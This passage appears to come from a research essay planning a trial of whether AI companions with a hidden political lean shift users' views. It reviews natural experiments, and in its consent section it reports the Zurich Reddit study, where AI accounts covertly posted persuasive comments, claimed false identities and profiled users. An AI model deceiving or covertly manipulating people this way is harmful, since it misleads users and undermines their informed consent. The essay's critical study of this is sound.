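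Even if the first survey explained 70% of the variance and nobody dropped out, a study with 200 to 300 people per arm could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.13 to 0.15 SD, roughly four times what Kalla found. The proposal also addresses a different question, whether ordinary AI use makes people more moderate or more extreme, so neither AI would be meant to persuade anyone. But the limitations it lists apply to any study of this kind. Participants may not use their assigned AI, people in the control group may use a different one, and six months may still be too short.

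### What researchers could learn without such a trial

Companies often change their models, and some of these changes come close to an experiment. The most useful are those that reach some users before others. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used one such case at Change.org, which gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. The researchers compared how petitions changed in the first three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same weeks.

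If a company released a companion with a new political lean in the same way, in one country but not another, researchers could survey users in both. Suppose support for a rent cap rose from 50 to 53 in the country with the new version and from 50 to 52 in the other. The estimated effect would be 1 point if opinion would otherwise have changed equally in both countries. That assumption is much riskier for politics than for the style of petitions, because countries have their own elections and scandals.

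The Change.org researchers knew who had access to the tool but couldn't reliably tell who had used it. Access and use can differ widely. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in which 17.9% of the customer service staff who received an AI assistant never used it, while 6.2% used it in every chat. A company can see usage in its own records, but outsiders usually can't.

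Most updates reach everyone at once, so researchers can only compare before and after. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compared political posts on Reddit before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Because the launch came three weeks after the 2022 midterm elections, the researchers repeated their analysis with false launch dates three weeks, six months and a year earlier. None of these showed polarization already under way, which makes the elections a less likely cause. However, the posts came from Reddit users in general, whether or not they had ever used a chatbot.

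Researchers must also know that a model's politics have changed, and how. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) put the same conversations about abortion to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. The two versions differed in what they answered and whom they answered, and the newer one was more willing to respond to conservatives. Counting refusals as neutral answers made the change disappear from the average. Because old models can become unavailable, as Grok 3 has, researchers who want to study an update must record the old model's answers in advance.

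Sometimes a company changes only a model's hidden instructions, which would be a cleaner test than a new model that may also be cleverer or friendlier. *Don't Change My View* (2025) develops a way to detect such changes and tests it on the instructions that xAI publishes for Grok 4 and a version rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the method works on long, realistic instructions as well as short, artificial ones, though this part of the study tested only one rewritten version.

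Outages are closer to random, since servers rarely fail because of their users' political views. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used ChatGPT outages to estimate how relying on it affected students' learning. It measured how many seconds of each outage overlapped with the time a student spent on a question. This method suits homework, where an hour without help matters, but an hour's outage would hardly change the effect of a political lean that takes months to shift a user's views. An outage also removes the whole companion, so at best it measures the effect of having one rather than the effect of its lean.

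None of these substitutes can replace the kind of cooperation Meta gave academics in 2020. A company already has the users and the logs, and it can change the companion's instructions for a random share of users. Researchers would no longer need to screen 400,000 people. But a company has little to gain from showing that its product can sway voters, and it would be tempted to publish only a reassuring result. The academics would need a contract that lets them register their analysis in advance and publish whatever they find. Even then, the company could choose to run the study when little was at stake, or on a model it was about to retire.

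### Consent and the Reddit experiment

The easiest way to keep participants from guessing a study's purpose is not to tell them they are in one. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 AI-written comments between November 2024 and March 2025. For each reply, the system wrote sixteen drafts and an AI judge picked the best. Some replies also drew on the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which other AI models had inferred from the user's earlier posts.

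Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed a personal or professional identity. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers who ran the experiment told the moderators only after it had ended. They apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and the subject was important enough to justify it.

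The moderators complained to the university, which formally warned the lead researcher. The university initially defended the project, arguing that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but its advice was not binding. The researchers then decided not to publish. Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* reports that the committee planned stricter oversight of future projects.

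The researchers had a point that the question is important, and covert influence is hard to study openly. People who post on this forum do ask to hear the other side, but they ask other people, and nobody had agreed to let a machine profile them. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also call the experiment unethical and argue for an alternative in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*.

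The secrecy didn't produce good evidence either. The accounts earned "deltas", which users award to comments that have changed their view. Users award deltas publicly and soon after reading, so a delta doesn't show what someone believes a month later.

A trial with companions would need more care than one on a public forum, because people tell a companion things they tell nobody else. Participants could agree that for the next year their companion may handle some topics differently, that researchers will classify their conversations, and that they will take other surveys whose purpose they will learn only at the end. They would know roughly what kind of information researchers were withholding, but not which issues it concerned or which side their companion would favor.

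This consent might weaken the effect. Orchinik and Rand's warning did, and so did Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure of the chatbot's instructions. But announcing the AI's aim made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts*, and a shopping study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had a similar result. In that study, 61% of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it, and 56% did so when they knew about the promotion and saw a label, a difference that was not significant. The share fell to 41% when the chatbot had to hide what it was doing, so concealment may reduce an operator's influence more than an honest warning does.

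A vague warning about "some topics" gives people less information than any of these disclosures did. Participants in all four arms would read the same form, so the comparison between arms would stay fair even if every effect were a little smaller than in real covert use. A small pilot could compare two wordings to measure how much the wording matters.

Debriefing people before the last survey would spoil the measurement of what lasts, but waiting leaves some people with slanted information for six months after their companion stops leaning. One compromise is to debrief a random half after the one-month follow-up and the rest at the end, which would also show whether an explanation undoes the change. The debriefing should give each person the arguments their companion used, corrections to any false claims, and the best case for the other side. Participants in the shopping study could revise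 their decision about keeping the product after learning what had happened, but voters can't revise a vote, so the trial should avoid issues that will be on a ballot before the debriefing, though it could still record turnout.

The trial should exclude minors and people in crisis, let anyone leave without losing their companion, and be no larger than necessary. Broockman and colleagues suggest adding a charge to a study's budget for the possible harm of each attempt to persuade someone. At $10 per attempt, this raises the cost of an inefficient canvassing study from about $1 million to $3.3 million, and that of a well-designed one from $20,000 to $30,000. By the same reasoning, a good first survey is worthwhile here because it cuts the number of people whose companions argue with them by more than two-thirds.

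### What each result would mean

The researchers should decide what counts as a small effect before they see any data. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation (SD) of 25, 0.05 SD is a little over 1 point, roughly the effect of an advertisement in a survey. An effect of 0.12 SD is 3 points, about the largest effect a college roommate seems to have in a year. Several of the results below could occur together.

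| Result | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| All leaning arms stay within 0.05 SD of the neutral arm, and the logs show that most users in the raising arm heard the arguments | Companions resemble campaign advertising, and more exposure would not help an operator much |
| The waiting arm barely moves, but the raising arm moves by 0.12 SD or more | Lack of exposure explains Kalla's small effect, and a companion that brings up politics is the main risk |
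| The raising arm barely moves, and the logs show users changing the subject or leaving | Companions give an operator little usable access, however persuasive their arguments are |
| In the paid conversations, people's own companions persuade more than the plain assistant | The relationship adds to the argument, as Barnes expected |
| In the paid conversations, both persuade equally | The arguments do the work, and a popular assistant is as great a concern as a beloved companion |
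| The gap from the neutral arm keeps growing for six months and largely survives the end of the lean | Influence accumulates, and short experiments understate what an operator could do |
| The gap levels off within three months and fades once the lean stops | An operator has to keep arguing, and has most influence just before a vote |
| Opinions move on unfamiliar issues but not on parties or candidates | Referendums and obscure policies are more exposed than national elections |
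| Attitudes move, but donations, signatures and turnout don't | Companions can change what people say they think without much effect on what they do |
| Attitudes stay put, but donations, signatures or turnout rise among people who already agreed | Companions are better at mobilizing supporters than at converting opponents |
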